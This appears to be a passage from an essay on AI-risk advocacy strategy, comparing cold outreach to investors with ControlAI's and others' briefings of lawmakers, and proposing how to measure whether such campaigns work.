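Suppose *b* is one in 3,000, another invented figure. In the hopeful version, each meeting has a one-in-300 chance of doing good, so the harm cancels only a tenth of the benefit, and the campaign's result falls from about 1 in 47 to 1 in 52. In the sceptical version, the benefit per meeting is one in 2 million, and the harm is more than 600 times as large. In that case, a better subject line would make the campaign more damaging because it would produce more meetings.

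But a sceptic should discount the harm too. If other investors would replace 95% of the money that a worried investor withholds from a developer, they would probably also have funded most of the new laboratory without the convert's help. If the same 5% is applied to *b*, the harm in the sceptical version is still about 33 times as large as the benefit. So whether the estimate is positive or negative depends less on how much investors matter in general than on whether the people met are more likely to slow AI down or to join in.

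The formula leaves out the harm that unanswered messages do to later senders, which should be small for 300 careful messages.

### The same hours spent on lawmakers

Campaigners know much more about cold outreach to lawmakers, because several have done it full time and published what happened. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes ControlAI's first months in Britain. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures, usually with a colleague. She began by looking for lawmakers with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to the others without an introduction worked better than she expected.

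One in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support the campaign publicly, although people had told ControlAI that no politician would endorse a statement about extinction. She attributes this partly to how little lawmakers had heard. Between 80% and 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks, and one staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. She opened with the 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories so that the claim did not rest on her own authority, but most executives would learn nothing new from that opening.

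Some lawmakers had objections that a short conversation could resolve. One said that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. When García Martínez asked whether boards always work perfectly, most people quickly saw the problem. She also followed up relentlessly and reports that nobody was angry and some thanked her, though an investor would probably be less grateful.

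According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the campaign had grown to 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, up from the earlier one in three. The longer list of names may have reassured later signatories, and the two figures may have been counted differently. lgonza belongs to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft, so the assessment is not independent.

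In Canada, ControlAI relied on a single employee, a former AI safety researcher. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports more than 200 briefings since July 2025 with over 135 of the country's roughly 428 federal lawmakers. More than 40 lawmakers now publicly support a similar statement.

Lawmakers in Washington are harder to see in person. Miotti and colleagues report that about one ControlAI employee briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months, while lgonza gives nine months for the same totals. ControlAI's page on its American work says the organisation has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives, but does not give a number of American supporters.

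Two earlier efforts in Washington relied on meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Many of the meetings came from a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy. About 10% of the offices were considering legislation, and around four staff members both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help. Many others were worried and glad that somebody else was working on it. Orpheus later wished for a draft bill to hand over, because people kept asking for one.

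The Center for AI Policy, a Washington non-profit that argued for strong AI safety laws, held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years before it ran out of money and closed in 2025. In three cases, or about one per 135 meetings, offices accepted its changes to bills they were drafting. A change to a draft has no effect unless the bill passes.

### What the counts leave out

None of these campaigns has published how many people it wrote to, so their success rates cover only lawmakers and staff who agreed to a meeting. People who ignored the email were probably less interested, so a sender who expects one in three of all recipients to sign will greatly overestimate the result.

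The size of each legislature does, however, set a lower limit on the share of people contacted who became supporters. According to lgonza, the 125 British supporters make up about 8.9% of the country's parliamentarians, so the share was at least that high even if ControlAI wrote to all of them. In Canada, 40 out of 428 is also about 9%. The estimate for investors, which assumes a generous reply rate, is two public steps from 300 people, or 0.7%.

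The comparison by hours is closer. ControlAI had about three people working on British lawmakers for 16 months, or four years of work, and won 31 supporters per person per year. At 1,700 working hours a year, each supporter took about 55 hours. The 120 hours needed for the investor campaign could instead win about two lawmakers, and the investor campaign might win the same number of public steps. But the figure for lawmakers comes from a real campaign and includes all its overheads, while the estimate for investors depends on everything going fairly well. On the other hand, ControlAI's three advocates had colleagues and a tested script, and a volunteer working alone would be slower.

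If the two campaigns yield equal numbers of public steps, the choice between them depends on *d* and *u*. A law binds every developer in the country at once, so it largely answers the race argument at home, although foreign rivals remain. Suppose a new law would keep half its effect and an investor's withdrawal would keep 5%. The investor's step would then have to be ten times as likely as the lawmaker's to change something in order to be worth as much. That might be true of a partner who is leading a developer's next funding round, but it almost certainly isn't true of a small shareholder.

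British lawmakers are also easier to reach than American ones, who matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. A British law could affect these companies only through their business in Britain.

### Support is not law

ControlAI's supporters have produced two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. MPs from three parties put the amendment forward in March 2026. It would let a minister order data centres or AI models to be shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May, when lgonza was writing.

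Public support can lead to a law, but the best British example was far larger than a cold outreach campaign. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion and led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. It had more than 120 staff and about 200,000 letter writers, and most politicians already accepted the issue.

US lawmakers had proposed many AI bills by September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, and another that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a third, which would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo,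 2026) reports that British lawmakers were also seeking a ban. But none of the bills in the House of Representatives was close to becoming law before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

The Democrats' large victory in those elections improved the prospects for AI legislation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which can otherwise block a bill indefinitely. President Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, to have a better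 chance.

It is uncertain how much of this activity the briefings caused. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* links the rush of proposals in September to the warning Jacob Coxon published when he left Anthropic. Lawmakers who had attended a briefing may have been more willing to take him seriously, but nobody has compared them with lawmakers who had not.

One commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objects that outreach to governments could easily backfire too, as earlier warnings did when they helped inspire new AI companies. A minister who comes to believe in superintelligence might want their country to build it first.

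### Staff, introductions and public campaigns

Coxon's warning suggests that company staff can have far more influence than strangers. A communications adviser told Hindustan Times that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before. Staff also have influence inside their companies, as their letter of July 2026 showed. But there are only a few thousand such people, and no account describes an outsider persuading Coxon to speak. Someone with legal or media experience could do more by helping employees who already want to speak than by writing to those who don't.

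Warm introductions bring more replies, can reach people who never read unsolicited mail, and make recipients more likely to trust what the sender says. If introductions had the same three- to ninefold advantage as personal connections in the survey of venture investors, 20 of them would bring between three and eight interested replies, compared with 13 from 300 cold messages. ControlAI has had more success with cold outreach than almost anyone, but it prefers introductions when it needs money. Miotti and colleagues ask readers who know a major donor to make an introduction, because that "goes much further than a cold email from us".

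Public campaigns reach far more people but influence each of them much less. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got ControlAI 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel had received about 8,000 in 2025 and early 2026. When ControlAI emails its subscribers asking them to contact their representatives, about 2% do. British subscribers sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 of the 125 supporters. That is one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, but each email cost the organisation almost nothing, and politicians may remember how many they received when they vote.

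Publicity also carries a larger risk of harm, because campaigners cannot choose who hears the message or how creators present it. One creator said his video about an AI experiment had flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and it then got 10 million views. After the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of people who predict disaster. One critic of both camps said the money flowing into them had polarised the subject, leading some policymakers to reject AI safety outright.

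### Telling within months whether it works

A polite reception is poor evidence that a meeting succeeded. García Martínez, like Orpheus and hath, warns that lawmakers and their staff will never say a meeting wasted their time, and recommends looking at what they do afterwards. Useful signs include an introduction to a colleague, a draft sent for comment or an offer to host an event.

A sender can decide in advance what would be a reason to stop, then compare the early results with the estimate. The timings below are suggestions.

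| When | What to count | The estimate predicts | Reason to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 messages | Interested replies | About 4 | None |
| Two months after the 300th message | Meetings held | About 6 | Fewer than 2 |
| Four months after | Introductions and other unprompted help | No prediction | None |
| Six months after | Public steps that mention extinction | About 2 | None |

If the true rate of interested replies were 4.3%, 100 messages would have only about a 1% chance of getting none. A sender who gets none should first check whether the messages are landing in spam folders. If 300 messages bring no interested reply, the true rate is probably below 1%. Finding no public steps after six months is weaker evidence against the estimate, because about one in eight campaigns would find none even if the estimate were correct.

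ControlAI counts a lawmaker's public declaration only if it follows a briefing and explicitly mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues report 21 of these in Britain and argue that, with numbers this clear, staff are in no danger of fooling themselves about their progress. Clear numbers do prevent vague claims of success, but the total can rise for years without any change at a frontier developer.

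A sender can measure *d* more accurately by asking each person they met, a few months later, what that person has done since. With an investor, the sender would want to know whether they asked the founders about test results, whether the founders answered, and whether anything about the results went into the funding agreement. A private question that leads to a contract clause is worth more than a signature, but a count of public steps would miss it.

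The sender could estimate the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway, by writing to a random half of the list and holding off on the rest for three months. News such as Coxon's resignation would affect both halves equally. Because only one public step is expected in each half, the sender could detect only a very large effect from a single campaign, so several senders would have to plan this together and pool their results.

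The sender should also track harm by recording how many recipients ask not to be contacted again, and how many people respond to a meeting by asking which AI company would be the safest to invest in.
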